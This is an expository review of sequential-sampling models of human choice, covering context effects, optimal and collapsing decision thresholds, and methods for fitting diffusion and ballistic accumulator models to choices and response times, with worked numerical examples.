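Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote object that loss aversion makes little sense for choices in which there is nothing to lose, such as picking the largest of three rectangles. Their multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator drops loss aversion, inhibition and moment-to-moment noise. It compares the options once, turns the results into mean drift rates, and leaves the rest to the straight-line race of the linear ballistic accumulator. For option i, the mean drift rate is

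v_i = I₀ + Σ (u_i − u_j)·exp(−κ·|u_i − u_j|),

where I₀ is a constant, u is the subjective value of an option on an attribute, and the sum runs over every rival j and both attributes. The exponential term is an attention weight, based on the idea that people look longer at values they find hard to tell apart.

Suppose that κ is 0.5, that A scores 4 and 6 on the two attributes and B scores 6 and 4, and that the inferior car scores 3.4 and 6. Both A and B beat the inferior car by 0.6 points in total. A's advantage is a single small difference, which adds 0.44 to its drift rate. B gains 2.6 points on one attribute and loses 2 on the other, and the weights shrink the gain more than the loss, so the comparison changes B's drift rate by −0.03. The comparison between A and B cancels out, so A now has the higher drift rate.

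The similarity effect requires the weight on disadvantages to fall faster with distance than the weight on advantages. With κ at 0.2 for advantages and 0.4 for disadvantages, and a serious rival at 3.8 and 6.2, the comparisons add 0.95 to B's drift rate, 0.51 to the rival's and 0.45 to A's. Trueblood and colleagues liken this imbalance to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a view. But the same imbalance favours extreme options over compromises. If the third car scores 2 and 8, which makes A the compromise, the comparisons add 0.88 to A and 1.43 to each extreme. The model corrects this by allowing subjective value to be a nonlinear function of the scores, so that a car with two middling scores can be worth more than one with a high and a low score. In a search of 3,840 parameter combinations, 348 produced the similarity and compromise effects together with the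 attraction effect for three kinds of inferior option.

The associative accumulation model, which Sudeep Bhatia published in 2013, attributes the change to attention. Each option draws attention to its strongest attributes, so adding one can change which attribute people think about. If car A scores 1 on economy and 3 on quality, and car B scores 3 and 1, the two attributes are equally prominent. Adding a third car that scores 0.5 and 2.5, worse than A on both, brings the totals to 4.5 for economy and 6.5 for quality. If attention follows these totals, quality gets 59% of it instead of 50%, which helps A.

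### Tests on data

The evidence against loss aversion comes from experiments by Trueblood and colleagues. In one series, people read how strongly each of two eyewitnesses incriminated three suspects and chose the most likely culprit. In another, they chose the largest of three rectangles, with height and width as the two attributes. The table shows how often, on average, people chose the option that the context should help and the one it should not. It also shows how much of the variation in choice proportions was explained by two of the models, each with four free parameters.

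| Task and effect | Helped option | Other option | Multi-attribute ballistic model | Decision field theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects, attraction | 53% | 40% | 92% | 94% |
| Suspects, similarity | 51% | 31% | 89% | 29% |
| Suspects, compromise | 48% | 38% | 94% | 34% |
| Rectangles, attraction | 51% | 46% | 62% | 90% |
| Rectangles, similarity | 37% | 32% | 49% | 21% |
| Rectangles, compromise | 42% | 40% | 75% | 56% |

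All three effects occurred in tasks where participants could not gain or lose a product, though the effects were small for the rectangles. One could replace the leaky accumulator's loss aversion with a general aversion to disadvantages, but Trueblood and colleagues note that nobody had shown whether such a model would still explain consumer choices. Their own model did much better than decision field theory on the similarity and compromise effects, and worse on the attraction effect for rectangles. They fitted only choices, and gave decision field theory a fixed, long decision time although participants had decided when to respond. They did not fit the leaky accumulator because it needs too much simulation. The comparison therefore shows that decision field theory did not fit these choice proportions well, but it does not rank all the models.

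Another experiment tested decision field theory's account of the compromise effect, in which preferences for the two extreme options rise and fall together. Usher, Elhalal and McClelland asked people to choose among three options and then sometimes told those who had picked an extreme that it was no longer available. If the account is right, the other extreme should often be the second choice, but people mostly switched to the compromise. Hotaling and colleagues replied that someone who picks an extreme probably cares more about one attribute, and so would prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. This reply is plausible, so the result is not a direct test of the correlation between the extremes.

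Time pressure also tests the models. Jonathan Pettibone gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at consumer products and found that the attraction and compromise effects grew with time, as all three fitted or simulated models predict. Decision field theory predicts that the similarity effect shrinks with time if people attend equally to both attributes, and grows if they attend more to the attribute on which the dissimilar option is best. The multi-attribute ballistic model predicts that the similarity effect grows, because random starting points matter less as evidence accumulates.

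Trueblood and colleagues tested this with two groups of 47 students. One group saw the suspects' evidence for 1, 2 or 5 seconds, and the other saw the rectangles for 250, 400 or 800 ms. The similarity effect grew with time in both tasks. But on control trials with a clearly best suspect, the students were right only 40% of the time after one second, against 33% for guessing. Many may not have finished reading and so guessed, and almost any model would predict weaker effects from people who guess. The rectangle task is a better test because accuracy on its control trials was 57% even at the shortest time.

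The effects can also interfere with one another. When Trueblood and colleagues tried to produce all three in a single experiment with suspects, their pilot studies showed a strong similarity effect, a weak attraction effect and no compromise effect. For consumer products, Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp found nearly the opposite pattern, with strong attraction and compromise effects and a weak similarity effect. Trueblood and colleagues obtained all three on average only after changing the range of evidence strengths for the compromise effect. Of the 65 students they analysed, 11% showed all three effects and 57% showed at least two. A group's average can therefore show all three effects even when few of its members do, and a model fitted to that average may describe hardly anyone in the group.

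The size of the attraction effect also depends on how far the inferior option is from the one it helps, but studies have found opposite patterns. In some, the effect shrinks as the inferior option gets worse, as decision field theory predicts when inhibition weakens with distance. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found that the effect grows. In the multi-attribute ballistic model, it grows and then shrinks as the inferior option becomes worse on both attributes, so the two findings could come from different parts of the same curve.

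## When should deliberation stop, and do thresholds fall with time?

Every model described so far ends a decision at a threshold, whose height researchers estimate from people's choices and response times. Estimating the threshold doesn't settle how high it should be or whether it should stay constant during a decision. Mathematicians have answered both questions for some simple cases, and psychologists have compared the answers with what people do.

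### Weighing evidence one sample at a time

Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. We keep a running ratio that starts at 1. After each toss, we multiply it by the probability of the result if the coin favors heads, divided by its probability if the coin favors tails. Heads multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and tails by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. We stop when the ratio rises above one preset limit, such as 9, or falls below another, such as 1/9.

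After heads, heads, tails, heads, the ratio is 2.25. The ratio first passes a limit when heads or tails leads by six, because 1.5⁶ is 11.4. If the two kinds of coin were equally likely at the start, the odds are then 11.4 to 1 in favor of the chosen kind, so the choice is wrong 8% of the time. Six heads in a row give the same odds as thirty heads and twenty-four tails.

Two other rules can reach about the same accuracy, but they need more tosses.

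| Rule | Errors | Mean number of tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when one side leads by 6 | 8% | 25 |
| Stop when one side reaches 24 | 8% | 40 |
| Toss 47 times and take the majority | 8% | 47 |

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no rule with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average than the ratio test. The proof assumes that the person knows both hypotheses exactly and is unsure only which is true. It also assumes that the samples are independent and that each carries the same penalty.

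This result also applies to the diffusion model with fixed thresholds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the test becomes a random walk. For a normally distributed sample y with mean +v or −v and variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio is 2vy/σ². The diffusion total is therefore proportional to the log ratio, and a threshold of θ corresponds to a ratio of exp(2vθ/σ²), which appears in the model's error formula.

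The second rule in the table, LaBerge's recruitment model, shows why an independent race is slower. It stops at 24 heads whether there have been 5 tails or 23, so it continues when the lead is already decisive and sometimes stops when the lead is tiny. Bogacz and colleagues found in simulations that accumulators that leak and inhibit each other do nearly as well as the diffusion model if the leak and the inhibition are equal and strong, because the decision then depends on the difference between the totals.

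The theory also gives the optimal starting point for the total, which is (σ²/2v)·ln(π/(1 − π)) when "bright" is correct with probability π. With v = σ = 1 and π = 0.7, that is 0.42. A rival proposal puts the starting point half as far from zero. Bogacz and colleagues compared both proposals with estimates from three earlier experiments, and the optimal starting point was closer to the estimate in all three.

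### How high a threshold pays best

The ratio test is the fastest way to reach a given accuracy, but it leaves open how much accuracy is worth having. One answer is to maximise the reward rate, the number of correct responses per unit of time. If p is the error rate, DT the mean decision time and D the rest of the trial (non-decision time plus the pause before the next stimulus), the reward rate is

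(1 − p) / (DT + D).

The table shows what a person with v = σ = 1 earns when D is two seconds.

| Threshold θ | Errors | Mean decision time (s) | Correct responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 19.7 |
| 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 | 15.0 |

Someone who waits until they are 98% sure earns no more than someone who guesses at once. Bogacz and colleagues proved that there is always a single best threshold, which satisfies

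exp(2vθ/σ²) − 1 = 2(v²/σ²)(D − θ/v).

A longer pause makes caution cheaper. If D is ten seconds, the best threshold rises to 1.45 and the error rate falls to 5%.

Eliminating v, σ and θ gives the optimal performance curve, a relation between error rate and decision time that has no free parameters:

DT/D = 1 / [1/(p·ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)].

A person who maximises reward rate should fall on this curve, however difficult the task. The curve is close to zero for very easy tasks, which need little time, and for hopeless ones, where guessing immediately is best. It peaks at an error rate of about 18%, where decisions should take about a fifth of D.

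*Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) describes two experiments that tested the curve. In one, 20 people judged the direction of moving dots. In the other, 60 judged whether most of the 100 positions on a screen held a star. Blocks lasted a fixed number of minutes, and participants knew that the goal was to earn as much as possible. The 30% who earned most were close to the curve. Most of the others were slower and more accurate than they should have been to maximize their earnings.

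People may dislike making errors. They may also misjudge the pauses between trials, and an account based on uncertain timing fitted the data best in a later comparison. A third possibility is that fine adjustment is not worth the effort, since in the example above a threshold a quarter too high reduces the reward by only 1%. Setting the threshold too high is also safer than setting it too low, because a threshold 0.3 too high loses that person about 0.6 correct responses a minute, compared with about 0.9 for one 0.3 too low.

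Later experiments disagree about how close people's thresholds are to optimal. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, review studies that found near-optimal thresholds, studies in which people were too cautious until they had practice and feedback, and one in which longer delays after errors made people's usual caution close to optimal. In some studies, people also became too cautious as the task got harder, although they should hurry once the evidence is weak enough.

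Taylor and colleagues tested whether the disagreement could come from how experimenters divide the session. In a 60-second block, quick responses leave time for more trials, but in a 40-trial block, people earn the most total points by being extremely careful. In the first experiment, 101 students judged the direction of 40 dots, of which only four moved together. The two groups with 40-trial blocks made 0.40 correct responses per second, and the two groups with timed blocks made 0.33 and 0.38. Fixed-trial blocks therefore did not push people away from a good balance between speed and accuracy.

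### Why the threshold should sometimes fall

A fixed threshold is optimal when the person knows how strong the evidence will be, but most experiments mix easy and hard trials. Suppose half the patches in a brightness task are clear, with a drift rate of +2 or −2, and the other half have no drift, so that any answer to them is right half the time. With σ = 1, the same total of accumulated evidence implies a lower chance of being right the later it is reached.

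| Time at which the total is +1 | Probability that "bright" is correct | Probability that the patch has no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 84% | 30% |
| 0.5 s | 78% | 42% |
| 1 s | 66% | 66% |
| 2 s | 53% | 94% |

If every patch were clear, a total of +1 would make "bright" 98% likely at any time. When clear and hard patches are mixed, a slow decision is a sign that the patch is hard. To keep the same confidence, a person would have to raise the threshold over time, and would mostly be waiting for evidence that never came. It is better to accept less confidence and move on to the next patch, which has an even chance of being clear.

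A deadline also makes the best threshold fall, even when the person knows the strength of the evidence. If three tosses of the coin remain, a lead of three can shrink to a tie at worst, so further tosses cannot improve the answer. A threshold of six must therefore begin to fall by the time five tosses remain, and must reach zero at the deadline. But when decision time is limited and difficulty varies, the best threshold can rise as well as fall, according to *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries*.

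Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) studies a person who does not know what the options are worth and learns about their values while deliberating. Suppose someone is choosing between two dishes whose difference in value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1. The person accumulates noisy samples of this difference, with σ = 1 per second. If the total is x after t seconds, the best estimate of the difference is x/(1 + t), and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + t).

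If the total is still zero after t seconds, perfect knowledge would improve the choice by $0.40/√(1 + t) on average, which is 40 cents at the start, 20 cents after three seconds and 8 cents after twenty-four. Long deliberation without a result suggests that the dishes are about equally good, so picking the wrong one loses little. If each second of thought costs the same, the person should require a smaller and smaller estimated advantage before choosing. But someone who knows that one dish is better by exactly $1, and not which one, would still gain 50 cents on average from perfect knowledge whenever the total is zero, and a fixed threshold is best.

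Fudenberg and colleagues classify choice data by how accuracy changes with decision time. The simple diffusion model predicts the same accuracy at every decision time, but a person who accepts weaker evidence as time passes will be less accurate on slow decisions. They cite reports that slow decisions are less accurate under ordinary conditions but more accurate when people have an incentive to be fast. Ratcliff's variable drift rates also make slow decisions less accurate with a fixed threshold, so the first finding does not establish that thresholds fall.

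### Urgency and collapsing thresholds

Models can reduce the evidence required for a choice over time in two ways. In a collapsing-threshold model, +θ and −θ move towards each other during the decision. In an urgency model, the thresholds stay fixed and a signal that grows with time amplifies the evidence. If the signal u multiplies the accumulated evidence, the product reaches θ exactly when the accumulated evidence reaches θ/u, so the two models can be equivalent.

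The urgency-gating model of Paul Cisek and colleagues goes further, as it has an urgency signal but hardly accumulates evidence. According to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, a filter with a time constant of under 250 ms makes old evidence fade quickly, so the decision depends mostly on what has just arrived.

All these models cut short the slowest decisions, which shortens the right tail of the response time distribution. A falling threshold would produce the almost symmetrical distributions seen in monkeys judging moving dots, which the standard diffusion model does not fit. Recordings from monkeys also show a build-up of neural activity that does not depend on the evidence and rises faster under speed pressure (*Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*).

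In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) consider the case for falling thresholds incomplete. Many supporting studies did not compare models quantitatively, and most of those that appealed to reward rate did not vary the rewards. In one of these studies, people's pay did not depend on their performance. The gain from letting the threshold fall may also be small.

In a 2015 survey that Boehm and colleagues summarise, Hawkins and colleagues fitted models with fixed and falling thresholds to data from many laboratories, including experiments on people and monkeys. Fixed thresholds fitted most participants better. Falling thresholds did better mainly after very long practice or when the experimenters delayed the reward for a correct response. Monkeys typically practise for a long time, so some of the apparent difference between species may come from training. Voskuilen and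 colleagues also found in 2016 that fixed thresholds fitted better, and the falling thresholds they estimated hardly fell.

Khodadadi and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, found that, whichever model they used, a threshold that changed with time fitted every participant better than a constant one. For most people the threshold fell, though its shape differed from the optimal one. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites work showing that people respond at lower levels of confidence as a deadline approaches, and that falling thresholds describe decisions about moving dots well when there is a time limit.

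These studies infer the threshold from choices and response times, so an error elsewhere in the model can distort the estimate. Kalburge and colleagues, in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, made the accumulated evidence visible. Participants watched a pigeon wander towards one of two piles of seeds and pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it would reach. The pigeon's position a moment before the key press showed each person's threshold.

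Most of the 60 people in the first group kept a nearly constant threshold that fell slightly over time. They raised it when wrong answers began to cost them coins. When easy and hard trials were mixed at random, a second group of 60 used about the same threshold for both, and it barely fell. This is evidence against the idea that people routinely lower their thresholds to cope with unknown difficulty. However, when the quality of the evidence changed at a predictable moment within each trial, people tended to adjust the threshold in the direction that would earn more. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2022) had shown that such adjustments can be optimal, and that thresholds of this kind explain response times better than constant or urgency-gated ones in a task with changing evidence.

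A model can limit long decisions while keeping its evidence thresholds constant. In Hawkins and Heathcote's *The timed racing diffusion model of decision making*, a separate accumulator tracks elapsed time and races against the evidence accumulators. If the timer wins, it triggers the response.

### Self-excitation

In *Self-excitation provides an alternative account*, presented in 2025, Wang, Evans and Donkin propose a different explanation for hurried decisions. They suggest that under time pressure, the accumulated evidence x adds to its own growth, so the drift becomes v + kx, where k is positive. This is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process from decision field theory with the sign of the leak reversed.

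With v = 1, k = 2 and no noise, the total reaches 1 in 0.55 seconds and 2 in 0.80 seconds, compared with 1 and 2 seconds when k = 0. Because the total accelerates, slow decisions finish sooner, much as they do when the threshold falls. Early evidence counts for more than late evidence, as in the snowballing version of decision field theory. Early noise grows too, which reduces accuracy. A formula from Bogacz and colleagues implies that a person with v = σ = 1 and k = 2 would still be wrong 16% of the time however high the threshold.

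Wang and colleagues fitted models to six data sets, with 179 people and more than 78,000 trials. A change in self-excitation was the only difference between speed and accuracy conditions that all six data sets consistently supported. Changes in threshold had little or no support. They add that a collapsing threshold could also produce the pattern but is less parsimonious. In a new experiment, early evidence influenced choices more than late evidence, especially when people had to be fast.

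The new experiment is the stronger evidence, because a falling threshold gives equal weight to all the accumulated evidence, whereas urgency gating gives more weight to the latest. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry pay more attention to whatever supports their first impression. If they are right, the usual explanation that hurried people lower their threshold, which goes back to the earliest models, is wrong for many experiments. Other groups need to test the result, since the effect of instructions on thresholds is among the most common findings in this literature.

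### Decisions that depend on context

The ratio test assumes a single source of evidence, but many decisions draw on two. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends the diffusion model to such decisions, including the flanker task, in which a person reports the direction of a central arrow and ignores the arrows around it. The online flock-of-birds game, which the linear ballistic accumulator fitted imperfectly, is a version of this task.

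Suppose that the outer arrows match the central one on 80% of trials. They are then useful evidence about it. If the evidence so far favours right-pointing outer arrows by a ratio of r to 1, an ideal observer multiplies the odds that the central arrow points right by

(4r + 1) / (r + 4).

This factor is 1 when r is 1, is 2.9 when r is 10, and never exceeds 4. When the outer arrows point the wrong way, they push the total towards the wrong response early in the trial, until evidence from the central arrow outweighs them. Fast responses on such trials therefore tend to be wrong, as they were for the players of the bird game. If the outer arrows matched the central one only half the time, the factor would always be 1 and the model would reduce to the ordinary diffusion model.

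A fixed threshold on the total is no longer optimal in general. The outer arrows add evidence quickly at first and then reach their limit, so the total does not drift at a constant rate. Two people with the same total may also expect to learn different amounts from further sampling, because one has already learned all that the outer arrows can reveal and the other has not. Shvartsman and colleagues compute the best policy by working backwards from the latest possible decision time. At each point, the person can respond, sample the central arrow, sample the outer ones or sample both, and each kind of sampling has its own penalty.

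In other tasks the context appears first and the person has to remember it. Imperfect memory then makes the total start from a different place on each trial. This gives a possible psychological meaning to the variable starting points that Ratcliff and others had added to the diffusion model to fit fast errors. With a single set of parameters taken from earlier work, Shvartsman and colleagues' model reproduces the general pattern of behaviour in several tasks. They consider it an open question whether people come close to the optimal policy or simply use a fixed threshold.

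## How are the models fitted to choices and times together?

Researchers use computer programs to estimate thresholds and drift rates from responses and response times, because they cannot observe either directly. Their conclusions that people in a hurry lower their thresholds, or that thresholds fall during a decision, depend on these estimates.

### One likelihood for both kinds of data

Most estimation methods use the likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded data are under a given set of parameter values. For each trial, the program subtracts the non-decision time from the response time and finds the height of the defective distribution for the person's response at the remaining time. It then multiplies the heights for all trials or adds their logarithms. The area under a defective distribution is the predicted probability of that response, so each height depends on both how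 often and how quickly the model predicts the response will occur.

Suppose a person makes ten decisions about equally hard patches. Five are correct with a decision time of 0.2 seconds. The other five have a decision time of 0.8 seconds, and four of those are correct and one is wrong. The table compares three explanations under the simple diffusion model with σ = 1.

| | Careful | Sharp-eyed but hasty | Guessing |
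|---|---|---|---|
| Drift rate v | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold θ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.873 |
| Predicted accuracy | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Predicted mean decision time | 0.76 s | 0.19 s | 0.76 s |
| Height for a correct response at 0.2 s | 0.90 | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| Height for a correct response at 0.8 s | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Height for an error at 0.8 s | 0.072 | 0.0045 | 0.28 |
| Log-likelihood of all ten trials | −5.7 | −15.2 | −9.1 |

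Accuracy alone does not distinguish a careful person from a hasty one, and mean decision time alone does not distinguish a careful person from one who is guessing. The joint likelihood of choices and times distinguishes all three. The ten trials are about 14,000 times as probable if the person is careful as if they are hasty, and 29 times as probable as if they are guessing.

The predictions depend only on the ratios of v, θ and σ, so modellers must fix one of the three to get a single best answer. They usually fix σ, some at 0.1 and others at 1. K.R.'s boundary separations of 0.073 and 0.186 in the brightness experiment become 0.73 and 1.86 when σ is 1, so readers who compare studies need to check which value each study used. In the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), many modellers fix the standard deviation of the drift rate for the wrong response.

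Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, derived a joint density for the answer to a test question and the time taken to answer it. In their simulations, adding response times improved estimates of the test taker's ability. Lowering the threshold, as a hasty test taker might, worsened those estimates more than halving the length of the test did.

### Three parameters from three numbers

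The EZ method, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman introduced in 2007, needs no search at all. It takes the proportion of correct responses P, and the mean M and variance V of the correct response times. For P above one half, it gives the drift rate v, boundary separation a and non-decision time T as

L = ln(P / (1 − P)),

v = σ · [L(P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4),

a = σ²L / v,

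T = M − (a / 2v)(2P − 1).

The first line gives the log odds of a correct response, which equal va/σ² in the simple diffusion model, so accuracy determines the product of drift rate and boundary separation. The variance of the response times then determines how to divide that product between them. The mean response time is used only in the last step, where subtracting the predicted mean decision time from it gives the non-decision time.

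The steps below use σ = 0.1 and a person who is correct on 80.2% of trials, whose response times have a mean of 0.723 seconds and a variance of 0.112 s².

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Log odds, L | 1.399 |
| L(P²L − PL + P − ½) | 0.1117 |
| Divided by V | 0.998 |
| Drift rate v | 0.10 |
| Boundary separation a | 0.14 |
| Mean decision time | 0.42 s |
| Non-decision time T | 0.30 s |

Users of the online calculator *The EZ-Diffusion Model* have to divide a variance in squared milliseconds by a million, not a thousand, to convert it to squared seconds. The formulas also fail when a person makes no errors, because the log odds are then infinite. Researchers often avoid this by counting half an error instead of none.

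The method relies on the variance, which a few very slow responses can distort. If one correct response in a hundred had taken 5 seconds because the person's attention wandered, the variance would rise from 0.112 to 0.292. The estimates would become 0.079 for drift rate, 0.178 for boundary separation and 0.08 seconds for non-decision time. According to *Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model* (2020), Ratcliff showed that such stray responses can make EZ estimates inaccurate, and that EZ estimates vary more than those from a method based on quantiles.

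EZ also assumes that the starting point is unbiased and that parameters do not vary between trials. Because it turns three numbers into three parameters, it always reproduces its input exactly, so a good fit does not show that these assumptions hold. Researchers can check whether response times are skewed to the right and whether errors take as long as correct responses. Data from the three students in the brightness experiment would fail the second check.

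A simple model can still measure effects better than a complex one. In *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (2017), Don van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues generated data from the full diffusion model and found that EZ was good at detecting differences between conditions. In *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (2025), Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove suggest that this is because noise in the fastest responses affects mean response time less than it affects other features of the data. That advantage would matter most when each person completes few trials.

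### Searching for the best values

To fit the whole distribution of response times, including those of errors, a program has to search for parameter values. It starts from a guess, calculates how well the guess fits, and adjusts it until no adjustment improves the fit.

In quantile fitting, the program divides the correct responses into six groups at the times by which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them have occurred, and does the same for errors. It then compares the number of responses in each group with the number the model predicts. If a person gives 160 correct responses in 200 trials, the second group contains 32 of them. If the model predicts 40 responses in that interval, the group adds (32 − 40)²/40, or 1.6, to a chi-square measure of misfit. The best parameters give the smallest total.

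This method is fast, and stray slow responses affect it little because a 20-second response counts the same as any other in the slowest group. However, it ignores differences within groups and needs enough errors to form groups. A rule of thumb is about ten errors per condition, so a person who errs on 5% of trials needs 200 trials per condition.

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that maximize the joint likelihood of the choices and response times, using every response time exactly. This is slow for the full diffusion model, because the program has to average over the possible drift rates, starting points and non-decision times for every trial and every set of parameters it tries. The method is also sensitive to very fast responses. If the non-decision time is 300 ms, a response at 150 ms has a likelihood of zero, which makes the likelihood of the entire data set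 zero. A single such response can therefore pull the estimated non-decision time below 150 ms.

One remedy is to assume that a small share of responses have nothing to do with the decision. If these make up 2% of responses and fall evenly on both keys and over 5 seconds, they add 0.002 to each trial's height, which then never falls to zero. The other common remedy is to delete responses outside fixed limits, but a lower limit of 300 ms, for example, would remove some of J.F.'s fast errors in the speed blocks, the kind of error that variable starting points explain. As Bitzer and colleagues note in *Perceptual decision making* (2014), the diffusion model itself predicts some very long times, so fitting it to data without the slow responses may slightly distort the estimates.

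Ohio State University's *The Diffusion Decision Model for Non-Specialists* lists the programs that first spread these methods beyond specialist laboratories, including fast-dm (2007) and DMAT (2008).

### Estimating individuals and groups together

Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values for each parameter. The modeller states a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. A program then combines the prior with the likelihood and draws thousands of parameter sets, each in proportion to its plausibility. If 95% of the sampled drift rates lie between 0.8 and 1.3, the modeller reports that range as a 95% credible interval. Modellers run several chains of draws from different starting values and check that they all settle in the same region.

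In a hierarchical version, each person's parameters come from a distribution for the whole group, and the program estimates both levels at once. Suppose drift rates in a group average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one person's data alone give an estimate of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives 1.12. With sixteen times as many trials, the standard error would be about 0.1 and the estimate 1.48. The group has more influence on the estimates for people whose own data are less precise.

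Many researchers instead estimate each person's parameters separately and then compare the averages as if they were exact measurements. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove warn that ignoring the uncertainty in these estimates can bias the comparison, and that in nonlinear models even very large samples may not remove the bias.

Hierarchical estimation takes a lot of computing time, since forty people with seven parameters each require 280 individual values, besides those for the group. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove reduce this time by replacing the likelihood of individual trials with the likelihood of the three EZ numbers. For the person in the worked example and 100 trials, the number of correct responses follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.802. The mean time is normally distributed around 0.723 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.033, and the variance around 0.112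 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The last figure is approximate, because its formula is exact only for normally distributed times and response times are skewed.

They tested the method on simulated experiments with 20 to 320 people and 20 to 320 trials per person. It estimated the effect of an outside variable, such as age or an experimental condition, without bias even with 20 people. For the same total number of trials, having more people usually gave more precise estimates of these effects than having more trials per person. But the method's estimates of average non-decision time were often too low, even in large samples, so they recommend it for measuring differences and relationships, not absolute values. The simulations also kept each person's parameters constant between trials, so the results show how the method performs when the simple model is true.

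EMC2, a package for the statistical language R, performs the full hierarchical analysis. Strickland and colleagues note that it includes the diffusion model, the LBA, the racing diffusion model and the lognormal race.

### Models without a usable formula

Many of the richer models have no likelihood formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, but they are easy to simulate, and modellers increasingly train neural networks on the simulations. One kind of network learns the likelihood. Given a parameter set, a response and a time, it returns the approximate height of the defective distribution, which a standard Bayesian program can use like any formula. Another kind, which the Python library BayesFlow trains, takes a whole data set and returns plausible parameter values directly. Training either kind takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, before the researcher has any data, and fitting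 each new data set is then quick.

*HSSM* (Fengler, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python toolbox that combines learned likelihoods with hierarchical Bayesian estimation. It lets researchers make a parameter depend on a measurement that changes from trial to trial, such as a brain signal. The paper's reviewers praised the toolbox's modular design but noted that the paper gives an overview rather than walking readers through its use. *SequentialSamplingModels.jl* (Fernandez, Makowski and Fisher, 2025) presents a Julia package for simulating and evaluating these models.

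*Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) describes a learned likelihood as a black box, because the network's weights have no psychological meaning and researchers can find errors only through numerical checks. The simplest diffusion model is useful for these checks because its exact likelihood can be calculated, but passing them does not guarantee accuracy for models whose exact likelihood nobody can calculate.

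A network also usually works for only one model. A researcher who frees a parameter, or replaces a fixed threshold with a falling one, has to train again. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to handle many variants of the diffusion, racing diffusion and circular diffusion models. They compared it with BayesFlow networks, each trained for one model and one of five experimental designs, and gave both approaches the same total of 32 million simulated data sets.

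| Model | Separate network for each design | One network for all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.078 | 0.091 |
| Racing diffusion | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| Circular diffusion | 0.075 | 0.087 |

The figures are normalized errors in the estimated parameters, so the single network loses a little accuracy. It loses more accuracy in describing how the parameters vary together. Even when Huang and colleagues trained one network per model, a classifier could distinguish its joint estimates from those of the separate networks 67% to 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. More training reduced the gap. CogFormer cannot yet fit hierarchical models, and adding a new kind of model requires further training.

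### When different parameters give the same data

A fitting program returns parameter estimates even when the data can't determine them. Researchers test for this with parameter recovery, in which they simulate data from known parameter values, fit the same model to those data, and compare the estimates with the true values.

Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, did this for the diffusion model and the LBA while varying the simulated error rate. They drew realistic parameter values from fits to 17 published experiments and simulated up to 100 data sets for each combination of model, error rate and number of trials. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated values. For the LBA, the threshold is measured from the top of the range of starting points, and the drift rate is the one for the correct response.

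| Trials | Errors | Diffusion: boundary separation | Diffusion: drift rate | LBA: threshold | LBA: drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 150 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 35% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 1,200 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 1,200 | 15% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
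| 1,200 | 35% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With 150 trials and 1% errors, the LBA's estimated drift rates are unrelated to the true ones. When errors are rare, both models also tend to overestimate drift rates and thresholds.

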